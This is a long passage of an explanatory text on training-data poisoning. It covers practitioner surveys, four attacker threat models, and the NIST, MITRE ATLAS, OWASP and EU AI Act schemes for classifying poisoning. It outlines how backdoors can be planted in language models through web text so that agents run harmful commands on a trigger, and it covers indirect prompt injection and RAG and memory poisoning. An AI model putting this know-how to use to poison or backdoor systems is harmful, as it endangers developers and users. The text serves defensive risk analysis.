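These rules show which combinations make sense, but not how often attackers have the access they need. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 people who build AI systems in industry what outsiders could reach:

| What the respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Outsiders cannot access the training data | 71.6% |
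| The training data is public | 6.6% |
| Outsiders can access the training data and submit inputs to the model | 4.7% |
| Outsiders can submit inputs and see outputs, but cannot reach the training data or parameters | 32.8% |
| Outsiders have no access to the data, inputs, parameters or outputs | 25.1% |
| The company fine-tunes models from third parties | 48.1% |

The rows overlap, and about a quarter of the respondents skipped at least one question about access. A backdoor attacker who must both poison the data and supply the trigger could directly attack only 4.7% of these systems, or about 13. For the 48.1% who fine-tune other companies' models, a dishonest supplier can also plant a backdoor without touching their data.

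Grosse and colleagues compared these answers with the attacks that Cinà and colleagues catalogued. Of 16 poisoning papers, 13 assumed that the attacker alters 10–30% of the training data, and the other three assumed more. Of 32 backdoor papers, 20 assumed 10–30% and 12 assumed less. In the survey, 30.3% of respondents took no training data from public sources and 20.4% took less than 10%. At most 10.7% took 10–30%, the least common range.

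This comparison is less damaging to the research than it looks, because an attack that needs 10% of the data also threatens a company that takes 60% from public sources. Grosse and colleagues similarly say that an attack that needs 5% would apply to 40.6% of the cases. The bigger problem is that no single attacker controls all the public data a company uses. Someone who spends $60 on lapsed domains gets about 0.01% of a large image dataset, so even a company that trains entirely on public data usually faces attackers who control far less than 10% of it.

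The word "closed" is also misleading. Among respondents who said their training data was inaccessible, 47.1% used nothing from public sources, but at least 42% used some and 10% took more than three-quarters of their data from them. An outsider without access to these companies' databases could still change a web page before the company copied it. The percentages are slightly inconsistent, since 47.1% of the closed group would be about 34% of all respondents, more than the 30.3% who reported using no public data. Grosse and colleagues probably calculated them from a smaller group.

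The weekly spam filter has the same weakness. Anyone with an account can add a labelled message to its training data, yet an engineer could truthfully answer that outsiders have no access to that data, because nobody outside the company can open the database. The engineer might also answer that none of the data comes from public sources, since customers' mail is private.

Grosse and colleagues recruited volunteers between April and July 2023 through social media, chat groups and personal contacts. More than three-quarters of the respondents worked for companies based in North America or Europe. The researchers estimate a margin of error of about six percentage points, but that assumes a random sample, which this was not. The respondents also described their own systems, and some may not have known every way an attacker could gain access.

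The survey left out people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. A company that builds its product on someone else's language model may have no training data of its own, or only a small fine-tuning set. It can keep that set private and still depend on a model that learned from web pages anyone could have written. For these companies, an attacker's access to the model developer's data matters more than access to their own.

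### Simple means and worst cases

An attacker with the access needed for data poisoning may still prefer an easier method. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that real attackers choose the easiest way to reach their goal, which is rarely an optimised attack on a model.

The main evidence comes from a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector could not classify 9,174 pages with confidence. Two of the researchers reviewed about half of these pages, stopping once they had found 100 that someone might have designed to fool the detector. The tricks were old and simple. For example, 25 pages changed how the company's name was written, 23 blurred the logo and 20 cropped it.

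This evidence concerns evasion, so it supports the argument about poisoning only by analogy. It also leaves out any page that the detector confidently misclassified. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove real attackers never compute gradients.

A second case, Facebook's spam defence, is more relevant to the 500 accounts. It has several layers, and the model that judges a post's content comes last. Earlier layers check whether the activity is automated, whether the account is fake or stolen, and whether it behaves like an ordinary user's. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer caught them. If the mail provider has similar checks, the spammer's accounts must pass them before any false report counts. Experiments in which researchers write poison straight into a dataset skip these checks.

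Researchers also tend to measure the resources an attack needs too narrowly. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human effort. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past seven detectors, the winning team sent 320 queries and finished on day 42, while a lone contestant sent 608 queries and finished on day 12. The winners had deliberately waited to see how others did, so the gap in dates overstates the difference in work, but the query counts alone would not have shown that difference. A poisoning budget of 500 examples can mislead in the same way, because it doesn't include the time needed to open accounts and make them look genuine.

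Apruzzese and colleagues also criticise threat models that make the attacker too weak. If an attacker with almost no knowledge or access succeeds using a very sophisticated method, the researcher should ask whether a simple method would have achieved the same goal.

The usual reply is that a defence must withstand the worst case, because nobody can know who will attack next. Steinhardt and colleagues took this approach by calculating an approximate upper limit on the damage that a broad family of poisoning attacks could do to a given defence. This limit still holds for new attacks within the family, whereas a list of the attacks that a defence has stopped gives little evidence about how it will handle new ones.

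Sophisticated attacks can also become easier to carry out. About half of the 88 papers published their source code, which later attackers can copy. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who argued in a 2022 Twitter discussion that the engineering in an evasion attack takes more work than the optimisation, because the attacker needs a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious feature in common. This work has probably become easier since then, because language models can now do some of it. Wang, Lu and Li showed that GPT-6 Astra could plant backdoors from a plain-language description.

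A developer with a limited budget should still begin by testing against attacks that need few resources. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse et al., 2024) traces many of 32 AI security incidents to neglect of ordinary security practice. Worst-case tests become useful when the developer must choose between defences, or when a breach would be so damaging that even a rare attacker matters.

### Four threat models judged

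*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real attacks, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It objects that some would not give a real attacker what they wanted. Academics carried out others against working products, and it is unclear who would do the same out of malice. These objections apply equally to threat models that nobody has yet acted on. The table describes two attackers on the weekly spam filter and two on a language model trained on web text:

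| Attacker | Goal | Access | Knowledge | Amount of poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spammer | Get pharmacy advertisements past the filter | Writes and labels messages | The filter uses reports | 500 messages |
| Saboteur | Make the filter fail on everyone's mail | Writes and labels messages | The training data, the algorithm and the defence | About 3,000 messages |
| Backdoor planter | Make an AI agent run a harmful program when it reads a trigger | Publishes web text | Little | Thousands of documents |
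| Propagandist | Make a chatbot favour a product or political view | Publishes web text | Little | As many pages as possible |

**The spammer is likely.** They need no optimisation and no secret knowledge, and they supply the test messages themselves. Bursztein's account of mass false reports against Gmail shows that real spammers have thought the method worth trying. Whether it pays depends on

profit = N × Δ × v − k × c

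where N is the number of advertisements sent after the retraining, Δ is the increase in the share that reaches an inbox, and v is the average profit on each extra message delivered. The spammer uses k accounts at a cost of c each. Take some invented figures. If the spammer sends a million advertisements and Δ is 8 percentage points, 80,000 more arrive. At a tenth of a cent each, they bring in $80. With 500 accounts at 10 cents, the attack costs $50 and makes $30.

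If the provider requires a phone number, which raises the price of an account to $1, the spammer loses $420. The provider can also cut Δ by giving less weight to reports from new accounts. Either measure makes misspelling the advertisement more attractive than poisoning, even though readers may trust a misspelled advertisement less.

**The saboteur is unlikely.** To match the attack by Koh and colleagues on the Enron spam dataset, the saboteur would need a copy of other people's mail and six times as many accounts as the spammer. Someone who broke into the provider's database to get that mail might be able to change the labels there without using any accounts.

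It is also doubtful that the saboteur would gain much. Engineers would notice the damage and could restore last week's filter. An extortionist or a rival provider might still profit from a few hours of disruption, but a cruder attack, sending dictionary emails, would suit them better because it requires no accounts and no knowledge beyond a word list. That attack may not work on a filter more complicated than SpamBayes, however. The provider should test its filter against the saboteur as a worst case, after it has dealt with the spammer.

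**The backdoor planter is possible, but has an easier option.** Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to plant a backdoor that makes a model output gibberish, but that has little value to a criminal. Running a program on a victim's computer would gain the attacker much more, but that backdoor is harder to plant. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, even 2,500 documents with a rare string as the trigger seldom made the agent issue the harmful command. By Graf's estimate of how many web comments survive into training data, placing 2,500 documents would take about 1.9 million attempts. The attacker would then wait months for a model that might not have learned the backdoor.

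The attacker must also put the trigger where the agent will read it, for example on a web page. Someone who can do that can attack today's agents without poisoning anything, by putting a harmful instruction on the same page (indirect prompt injection). A backdoor is worth the extra effort mainly if agents have learned to ignore such instructions, or if the trigger must look harmless to anyone who inspects the page. Backdoor attacks suit a patient, well-funded attacker, such as a state intelligence service, better than an ordinary criminal.

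**The propagandist is the most likely of the four to try poisoning, but the least certain to succeed.** They need no trigger, because every user who asks about the subject is a potential victim. They also have little need to hide, since publishing an opinion is legal in many countries. The pages are cheap to publish and can also influence human readers and search engines, so poisoning may be a free by-product of ordinary propaganda. DFRLab considers it almost certain that the Pravda network is already trying to influence language models.

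Honest pages on the same subject compete with the propagandist's, and a network of 40,000 articles is small compared with everything written about a major war. Later training may also remove much of the effect, as clean fine-tuning did in Graf's models. The result is also hard to measure, because a chatbot's answer may come from a web search instead of training.

Poisoning is more likely to work on subjects that few other people write about. If a fraudster invents a pharmacy and publishes 300 pages praising it, those may be the only pages about it in the training data. But a chatbot that searches the web could find them within days, so the fraudster may get what they want long before any model trains on the pages.

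## How NIST, MITRE ATLAS and OWASP classify data poisoning

If the mail provider finds 500 false reports in its weekly training set, it may have to log the incident, explain it to an auditor and ask its suppliers whether they have seen the same thing. Shared names for attacks make this easier, and three organisations publish widely used ones. NIST, the US standards institute, defines terms for the research field. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, keeps ATLAS, a database of what attackers do at each step of an operation. OWASP, an open software security community, ranks the risks that application developers should address first. The European Union's AI Act also names data poisoning in a legal requirement for high-risk systems.

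### NIST: goals and capabilities

Vassilev and colleagues wrote NIST's 2025 report, AI 100-2 E2025, to give later standards and guides a common vocabulary. Its use is voluntary, and it doesn't recommend how much risk an organisation should accept. It covers attacks that exploit the way models learn from data and excludes ordinary break-ins, which older cybersecurity schemes cover.

The report treats predictive AI, such as the spam filter, separately from generative AI. It sorts attacks by the stage of learning at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For predictive AI it names six capabilities:

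- training data control: inserting or modifying training examples
- model control: changing the parameters, or sending false updates in federated learning
- testing data control: altering inputs after deployment
- source code control: changing the learning program or a library it uses
- query access: sending inputs to the model and seeing its answers
- label limit: having no control over the labels of the poisoned examples

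Label limit restricts the attacker, so an attacker with more items on the list isn't necessarily more powerful. The spammer with 500 accounts has training data control, testing data control and query access. A spammer without accounts, who can only send mail and hope it enters the training set, also has a label limit.

Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical because they use only the interfaces open to any user. That reasoning fits evasion better than poisoning, since a poisoning attacker who knows nothing about the model must still get data into its training set.

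The index at the front of the report gives each class of attack an identifier and lists it under the goals it can serve:

| Class | Identifier | Goals in predictive AI | Goals in generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | NISTAML.013 | Availability | Availability, integrity |
| Clean-label poisoning | NISTAML.012 | Availability, integrity | Not listed |
| Clean-label backdoor | NISTAML.021 | Integrity | Not listed |
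| Backdoor poisoning | NISTAML.023 | Integrity | Integrity, privacy |
| Targeted poisoning | NISTAML.024 | Integrity | Integrity |
| Model poisoning | NISTAML.011 | Availability | Not listed |
| Model poisoning | NISTAML.026 | Integrity | Not listed |
| Model poisoning | NISTAML.051 | Supply chain | Supply chain |

NIST gives model poisoning a different identifier under each heading but uses the same one for backdoor poisoning under integrity and privacy. The digits therefore don't reliably indicate the attacker's goal. For example, NISTAML.01 stands for availability, but NISTAML.013 also appears under integrity for generative AI.

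The pharmacy spammer is hard to place in NIST's taxonomy. The spammer wants to violate integrity, but for predictive AI the plain "data poisoning" class appears only under availability. Clean-label poisoning doesn't fit because the labels are false, nor does backdoor poisoning, because there is no trigger. Targeted poisoning is closest, although the NIST report describes it as affecting a few samples and the spammer may send a million advertisements. Subpopulation attacks would describe this goal well, but they have no identifier.

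Two other attacks from the research don't fit the index well. Energy-latency attacks (NISTAML.014) need only query access, so sponge poisoning, which tampers with training to waste energy, has to go under model poisoning. For generative AI, the index adds a fourth goal, misuse, in which the attacker gets the model to do what its developer forbids, but it lists only prompt injection there. Rando and Tramèr's backdoor, a secret word that unlocks forbidden answers, serves that goal but would have to go under backdoor poisoning as an integrity violation.

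The 2023 edition separated predictive from generative AI, but it had no identifiers and called the fourth goal "abuse", a word that is still in the 2025 report's keywords. Most of the index is on page x of the 2025 report, and NIST has said that this page has an error it may correct in a future revision. Anyone copying the identifiers into a compliance document should check NIST's notice first.

### MITRE ATLAS: steps in an operation

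MITRE has long kept ATT&CK, a catalogue of ordinary computer attacks. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) write in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that traditional security models are still essential but miss the attack paths that AI introduces. ATLAS covers those paths and, like ATT&CK, is organized into tactics and techniques. A tactic is the attacker's goal at one step, such as getting into the system, and a technique is a way of achieving it.

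MITRE ATLAS's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* (2026), the data file for release 2026.07, contains these entries on poisoning. The tactics come mainly from Vectra AI's *Data poisoning*, a security company's guide to the same release:

| Entry | What the attacker does | Tactic | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AML.T0020 Training Data Poisoning | Adds, removes or changes training data or labels | Persistence | Realized |
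| AML.T0115.000 Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: Datasets | Puts a poisoned dataset where others will find it | Resource Development | Demonstrated |
| AML.T0115.001 Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: Models | Does the same with a model | Resource Development | Realized |
| AML.T0010.002 AI Supply Chain Compromise: Data | Reaches the victim through a dataset or labelling service | Initial Access | Realized |
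| AML.T0010.003 AI Supply Chain Compromise: Model | Reaches the victim through a downloaded model | Initial Access | Realized |
| AML.T0018.000 Manipulate AI Model: Poison AI Model | Changes the weights, directly or through training | AI Attack Staging, Persistence | Demonstrated |
| AML.T0070 RAG Poisoning | Plants documents that a language model will look up | Persistence | Demonstrated |
| AML.T0080.000 AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory | Plants false entries in an agent's memory | Persistence | Demonstrated |

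MITRE introduced the maturity ratings in September 2025. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines a "Feasible" technique as one that has worked in research. A "Demonstrated" technique must have been tested on a realistic system, and a "Realized" technique must have been used by an attacker in a real incident.

MITRE ATLAS lists Training Data Poisoning under Persistence because the behaviour can remain in the model after the poisoned data is gone. The current entry is broader than the one it replaced, which MITRE's site for defenders, D3FEND, still uses for *Poison Training Data*. The old text describes changing data or labels to plant a vulnerability that a trigger activates later. The new text adds removal of data, general damage, biased behaviour and manipulation of "feedback and data-collection processes", so it now clearly covers the spammer's false reports.

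ATLAS attaches case studies to its techniques. AML.CS0009 covers Microsoft's chatbot Tay. AML.CS0028 covers a 2023 exercise in which researchers found more than 8,000 private container registries (stores of packaged software) exposed on the internet. According to Vectra AI, about 70% of the registries let outsiders write to them, and they held more than 1,000 AI models. Anyone with write access could have replaced a model with a tampered copy, so the case concerns model poisoning and careless security more than training data.

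ATLAS is practical for defenders because it links techniques to countermeasures. Vectra AI counts seven countermeasures for Training Data Poisoning, including cleaning the data, recording where it came from and controlling access to it. It found none for AI Agent Tool Poisoning (AML.T0110), in which the attacker tampers with a tool that an agent uses.

ATLAS gives much less detail about the attacker's goal than NIST does. Dictionary emails, clean-label attacks and backdoors planted through web text all belong under AML.T0020, so that entry's "Realized" rating doesn't show that every attack it covers has happened. Tay's users, for example, succeeded without optimisation or a hidden trigger, so their success isn't evidence that anyone has carried out a feature-collision attack.

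Supply Chain Compromise: Data covers both poisoned examples and ordinary malware hidden in a dataset, so an incident of either kind could support its "Realized" rating. In July 2026 the model-sharing site Hugging Face disclosed an attack that did not require training a model, in which a malicious dataset exploited the site's processing software to run code on one of its machines.

### OWASP: risks for people who build applications

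OWASP's 2023 list of risks for applications built on language models included Training Data Poisoning as LLM03. The 2025 list renamed the entry Data and Model Poisoning and numbered it LLM04:2025. Promptfoo's *Defending Against Data Poisoning Attacks on LLMs* says the entry used to cover only training and now covers pre-training, fine-tuning and retrieval from outside sources. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* also covers downloaded models, including those whose files run malicious code when loaded.

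OWASP's 2025 entry calls data poisoning an integrity attack, but the consequences it lists include degraded performance, which NIST would usually put under availability. The entry also covers some cases with no attacker, such as users unknowingly entering confidential information that the model might reveal in a later answer.

OWASP (2026) published its current list on 3 August, with Data and Model Poisoning as LLM05:2026. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that this entry has absorbed attacks that subvert a model through fine-tuning. According to Vectra AI, the new definition covers manipulation by an "adversary (or unsafe process)". An honest user who presses the wrong button could therefore contribute to poisoning as OWASP defines it, but not as NIST does.

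The weekly spam filter probably doesn't belong on the LLM list, because a filter that counts words is not a language model. OWASP has a separate Machine Learning Security Top 10, still a draft, with separate entries for ML02:2023 Data Poisoning Attack and ML10:2023 Model Poisoning. The provider's mail assistant is a language model, so it belongs on the LLM list. A company running both systems has to use both lists, even if the same spammer is attacking both.

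OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, released in December 2025, also applies if the assistant can send mail or remember past conversations (OWASP, 2025). Its ASI06 entry, Memory and Context Poisoning, covers false notes planted in an agent's memory. Invicti explains that the LLM list covers a model used as a component of an application, while the agentic list covers a model that acts, with its own tools and memory. Many systems fit both descriptions.

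### The wording of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires cybersecurity measures for high-risk AI systems, which the Act defines by their use, for example in hiring or law enforcement. Spam filtering isn't on its list of high-risk uses. The measures must include, "where appropriate", ways to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that try to manipulate

- the training data set, which the Act calls data poisoning, or
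- pre-trained components used in training, which it calls model poisoning.

iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, a draft European standard, repeats the two definitions almost word for word, so they will probably shape how companies show compliance.

The Act's definition of data poisoning is close to the usual one, but its definition of model poisoning is unusually narrow. The model poisoning definition fits a downloaded model that the developer then fine-tunes. It fits less well if the developer uses the model unchanged, because the model was not a component of any training the developer did. A false update in federated learning isn't obviously a pre-trained component either.

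Article 15 also requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their outputs or performance. Read literally, the sentence on data poisoning covers a paid labeller who plants a backdoor, but this broader one may not, because the labeller has permission to label the data. The courts have not settled how broadly the wording applies, so a cautious developer would treat the definitions as a minimum.

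### Six cases in every scheme

The table classifies six attacks under each scheme. For OWASP, it uses the machine-learning list for attacks on classifiers and the 2026 list for attacks on language models.

| Attack | NIST | MITRE ATLAS | OWASP | AI Act, Article 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels in the spam filter | NISTAML.013 if the goal is general damage; NISTAML.024 is closest if certain mail should pass | AML.T0020 | ML02:2023 | Data poisoning |
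| Clean-label attack on one chosen email | NISTAML.012 or NISTAML.024 | AML.T0020 | ML02:2023 | Data poisoning |
| Backdoor planted through web text | NISTAML.023 | AML.T0020, with AML.T0010.002 if the text arrives through a compromised data source | LLM05:2026 | Data poisoning |
| Tampered model that the victim downloads | NISTAML.051 | AML.T0018.000, AML.T0115.001 and AML.T0010.003 | LLM05:2026 and LLM04:2026 Supply Chain | Model poisoning, if the victim trains it further |
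| Poisoned document in a retrieval index | NISTAML.015 Indirect Prompt Injection | AML.T0070 | LLM05:2026 and LLM09:2026 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Neither term; possibly an input designed to cause a mistake |
| Federated client that sends false updates | NISTAML.011 or NISTAML.026 | AML.T0018.000 is closest | ML10:2023 | Neither term clearly fits |

Several of these placements are judgements, because an attack can meet more than one definition and the bodies don't classify these exact cases themselves.

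### Where the schemes disagree, and what it costs

ATLAS puts flipped labels and clean-label attacks under the same entry, AML.T0020. A provider that has a second person check every label could reasonably record a countermeasure for that entry, even though it has done nothing about poison with correct labels. NIST's separate class for clean-label poisoning would expose that gap. But NIST's scheme is harder to use after an attack, because the right class depends on the attacker's goal, which the investigator may not know. Someone who finds 500 wrong labels can file them under AML.T0020 immediately, and add a NIST identifier after working out which mail the retrained filter treats differently.

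The most consequential disagreement is probably over retrieval. If someone plants a false document in the index that the mail assistant searches, the assistant may start recommending a fraudulent pharmacy. OWASP's 2025 entry counts tampering with embedding data, the numerical form in which such an index stores text, as data poisoning. NIST classifies the attack as indirect prompt injection. Under the Act, it isn't data poisoning if that term means tampering with the training set.

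An engineer who reads "data poisoning" in the incident log may clean the training data and retrain the model, but neither step removes the poisoned document from the retrieval index. An audit limited to training data would also miss the attack. A survey that uses OWASP's heading will count retrieval attacks that a survey using NIST's classes leaves out, so their totals can't be compared. ATLAS has a separate entry for retrieval, which avoids this confusion.

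OWASP's countermeasures for LLM04:2025 include storing user-supplied information in a vector database, so that developers can adjust it without retraining the model. This moves the data from training to retrieval and makes a bad entry much easier to remove. But vector databases have their own weaknesses, which the 2025 list covers under LLM08 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, so developers have to check for both risks.

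A tampered model that a victim downloads has three ATLAS entries because the attacker has to alter the model, publish it and get the victim to use it. Each step is a separate chance to stop the attack, for example by checking who published the model before downloading it. But an analyst who counts entries will count the attack three times. The same attack belongs under both poisoning and supply chain in OWASP's list. If a company gives each risk on the list to a different team, each team may assume that the other is checking downloaded models.

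Model files that contain ordinary malware make the boundary of data poisoning even less clear. In May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer reported a repository whose loading program installed password-stealing software. The repository had reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads. Vectra AI calls this artifact poisoning. ATLAS has a separate sub-technique for it, Embed Malware (AML.T0018.002), and the 2025 OWASP entry mentions it as a risk beyond data poisoning. NIST would leave most of it to traditional cybersecurity. A company that reads about the incident as "poisoning" might test for backdoors when the right response is to scan the file for malware.

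NIST explicitly names false updates from federated clients and considers model poisoning most prevalent in federated learning and supply-chain attacks. ATLAS's general wording about interfering with a model's training covers such updates, but the entry doesn't mention federated learning. The 2025 OWASP entry recommends federated learning as one technique for testing a model's robustness. A builder who reads only OWASP's list could adopt federated learning for safety without knowing that it gives every client a way to tamper with the shared model.

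MITRE ATLAS identifiers can change between releases. On 31 July 2026, MITRE merged three entries for publishing poisoned datasets, models and agent tools into AML.T0115. The dataset entry was previously AML.T0019, which MITRE D3FEND's *Publish Poisoned Datasets* still lists. An automated rule that searches incident reports for AML.T0019 will miss those filed under the new number. ATLAS grew from 66 techniques in September 2025 to 101 in the July 2026 release, and MITRE has released new versions about once a month.

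OWASP numbers its entries by rank, so poisoning's identifier changed when it fell from fourth to fifth. "LLM04" without a year can now mean either poisoning or supply chain. The new list makes comparison somewhat easier by putting its links to nine other frameworks in a single appendix and naming the version of each. However, Vectra AI found that this appendix links poisoning to ATLAS only by tactic, with no technique numbers. A link to the Persistence tactic doesn't help a developer much, because the tactic also includes RAG Poisoning and tampering with an agent's memory.

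A provider can avoid most of these problems by recording, for each incident, a plain description of what the attacker changed and the identifiers with their versions. For the spammer, the description would be "500 false 'not spam' reports, filed by users before the weekly retraining". The identifiers would be AML.T0020 in ATLAS 2026.07, ML02:2023 and, provisionally, NISTAML.024. If MITRE renumbers its entries again, the provider can use the description to find the new identifier.

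## How practitioners rank data poisoning among threats

OWASP put data poisoning fifth on its 2026 list of risks for language-model applications, down from fourth. Surveys of people who build and defend AI systems give less consistent rankings. Poisoning tends to come first when researchers show respondents a list of attacks on machine learning, but far fewer respondents mention it when they name their own worries.

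Surveys also measure different things: how much people worry about poisoning, how likely they think it is, whether it has happened to them and what they spend on preventing it. An engineer at the mail provider could, without contradiction, call poisoning very relevant to the weekly filter, expect no attack this year and spend nothing on prevention.

### One vote per organisation

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), a group at Microsoft, interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives*. At each one they spoke to a developer who built models and to someone responsible for security. They went through 11 attacks and asked which single one would affect the organisation most:

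| Attack | Votes |
|---|---|
| Poisoning | 10 |
| Model stealing (copying a model by querying it) | 6 |
| Model inversion (reconstructing training data from a model) | 4 |
| Backdoored models | 4 |
| Membership inference | 3 |
| Adversarial examples (evasion) | 2 |
| Five others, including attacks on the supply chain | 0 |

The votes add up to 29, one more than the number of organisations, and Kumar and colleagues do not explain why. The extra vote could not have changed which attack came first, but a different list of categories could have. Merging poisoning with backdoors gives 14 votes, nearly half the total. Merging only the three attacks that extract information from a model gives 13, more than poisoning's 10.

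Supply-chain attacks got no votes, but some respondents may still have feared a tampered model from a supplier. Kumar and colleagues cite the same example paper for supply-chain attacks and backdoored models, so someone worried about a backdoor in a downloaded model could reasonably have chosen either.

Kumar and colleagues suggest that poisoning caught companies' attention because of Microsoft's chatbot Tay. A financial technology company told them that it used machine learning to suggest products to customers and feared inappropriate recommendations "like attack on Tay". This explanation is plausible but based on one interview. Tay also learned from anyone who talked to it, which may not be true of a system that recommends financial products.

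The vote shows which attack on machine learning people feared most, but not how much they feared it. One security analyst called attacks on machine learning "futuristic" and named targeted phishing and malware as the top threats. Only five of the 28 organisations had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, so at least about half of the votes for poisoning came from organisations without it. The sample also leaned towards security, with ten cybersecurity companies, and it included no startups.

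### What practitioners name without a list

For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 people who worked with machine learning, recruited mostly through direct messages and online communities. About 82% reported knowledge of machine learning, but only 35% reported knowledge of security.

The first question asked participants to name the most pressing security challenges in their AI work, before the questionnaire had described any attack. Seven answers named poisoning, three evasion and one model stealing. Another 35 concerned ordinary security, such as controlling who can log in. The largest group, 52, concerned data, often in phrases as vague as "data security". Poisoning was the attack on machine learning that participants named most often, but it made up only about 5% of the roughly 150 concerns the researchers sorted.

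The questionnaire then described five attacks and asked how relevant each was to the participant's work. Poisoning had the highest average rating:

| Order in the questionnaire | Attack | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Poisoning | 2.37 |
| 2 | Evasion | 1.99 |
| 3 | Backdoor | 1.76 |
| 5 | Membership inference | 1.71 |
| 6 | Model stealing | 1.71 |

The fourth question described an impossible attack, to check whether people were paying attention, and it scored 0.26. Without that question, the ratings never rise from one question to the next. Grosse and colleagues could not randomise the order and suspect that participants got tired, so they don't treat poisoning's lead as a statistical finding. The averages also include people who gave no rating, which could have further lowered the scores for later questions. Answers to the open question are better evidence that poisoning leads the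 other attacks, though only seven mentioned it.

The questionnaire's wording also affected what people rated. It described poisoning as altering training data to harm the model's performance, which is closest to an availability attack, and listed backdoors separately. It had no question about making a model fail on one chosen input or one group of people. A participant worried about a spammer getting one kind of advertisement past a filter had to choose the closest description.

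The 40 participants who reported knowledge of attacks on machine learning were more worried about poisoning, rating it 2.88 on average, compared with 2.17 for the other participants. Learning about an attack may make it seem more threatening, or worried people may be more likely to study it. Grosse and colleagues could not tell which came first.

Concern was much higher than the expected likelihood of an attack. Only 17.2% of participants thought an attack on their AI systems in the next 12 months was likely or very likely, and about half thought it unlikely or very unlikely. Those who expected an attack were more concerned about poisoning, but those who had already experienced one were not.

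### Why people worry about it, and why they don't

Grosse and colleagues also asked participants to explain their ratings. These were the most common explanations that gave an actual reason:

| Poisoning is relevant because | Answers | Poisoning is irrelevant because | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| It matters in our application | 10 | Outsiders cannot reach our data | 14 |
| It would make the model perform worse | 9 | It does not apply to our use case | 9 |
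| It could affect safety | 9 | No attacker would be motivated enough | 8 |
| A real attacker might do it | 5 | People check our data | 5 |
| It would lead to wrong decisions | 4 | We have another defence | 5 |

One participant who used AI for security considered tampering with training data one of the best ways for attackers to evade the system. Some of the data for a spam filter or malware detector comes from the people the model is supposed to stop. By contrast, another participant's company ran its own clinical studies and thought interference with them very unlikely.

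The most common reason for dismissing poisoning, that the data is inaccessible, may often be mistaken, since many of the 271 builders in the later survey who gave this reason also used public sources.

### Labellers who feared automation

In the survey of 139 people, 24 said that someone had circumvented their AI systems at least once. Asked for their most severe case, two described poisoning and three described evasion, though the two evasion cases involving self-driving cars may have been accidents. Six described data breaches, four described ordinary attacks such as hijacking computers to mine cryptocurrency, and nine gave no usable details.

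One of the poisoning reports said only that someone had retrained systems to give false outputs. The other said that employees of a partner company who labeled training data felt threatened by automation and would "either stall or sabotage the labeling effort", which harmed the models.

Deliberately choosing wrong labels is data poisoning by the usual definition, while stalling only delays a project. The saboteurs had legitimate access to the data and would have needed no knowledge of the model. Fourteen participants had dismissed poisoning because outsiders could not reach their data, but keeping outsiders out would not have protected them from this attack. The report comes from one anonymous participant, who may have mistaken careless work for sabotage.

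The same thing could happen at the mail provider. Suppose 20 people hand-label 40,000 messages a week, and five of them believe that a better filter will cost them their jobs. If those five each mislabel one message in ten, they add 1,000 false labels, twice as many as the spammer with 500 accounts. Having a second person check each label catches a lone saboteur but works less well here, because the second person may share the grievance.

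A few other participants said they had seen poisoning, but their cases were weaker. One had seen it in an authorised security test. Another described a flood of one family of malware that made a detector worse, and blamed a badly configured filter.

### Small studies and blurred categories

Surveys are hard to interpret when respondents don't separate attacks on machine learning from other problems. Bieringer and colleagues interviewed 15 practitioners for *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2022) and reported that ordinary security and attacks on machine learning were "mingled in participants' mental models", as quoted by Kakkad and colleagues. They also found evidence of simple attacks on AI systems in industry. Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 people for a 2023 study and found that a main obstacle to awareness was lack of exposure to attacks on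 machine learning and to the relevant tools.

Kakkad and colleagues surveyed 12 professionals recruited through a conference in March 2023 and a university alumni site. They asked the eight who had worked with neural networks what an attacker might be able to do to one. Five chose poisoning the training data, two chose altering the input and one chose reverse engineering the model. Because the question was about what is possible, the answers don't show that the five were worried about poisoning. Five of the 12 had encountered a security problem in a machine-learning project, but the problems participants described concerned privacy, general security, reverse engineering and evasion, not poisoning.

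The same study reports that people with a background in security were more concerned about attacks on machine learning. Going by the numbering in the questionnaire, the study measured concern by agreement that machine learning is "essential in today's computer ecosystem". Someone could agree with that statement without worrying about attacks.

The most detailed recent interviews about language models are with people who defend company networks. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 of them at 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. Participants rated five risks of using language models in this work: invented answers, bias, declining performance over time, data leaks and over-reliance on the model. They rated over-reliance highest.

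Thurner and colleagues deliberately left attacks off the list, but many participants brought up prompt injection and data poisoning anyway and expressed strong concern. The study therefore does not show where they would have ranked poisoning. Most of their specific examples concerned prompt injection or language models with too much access to company files.

These participants also had little influence over training data. Most used a commercial model, and several said their teams lacked the data or expertise to fine-tune one. One engineer said bias in the training data was "really not up to us" but up to the company providing the model. Customers of a commercial model likewise cannot inspect or remove poisoned pre-training data. They can act on prompt injection more easily because the hostile text passes through their own systems.

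### Did a quarter of firms suffer poisoning?

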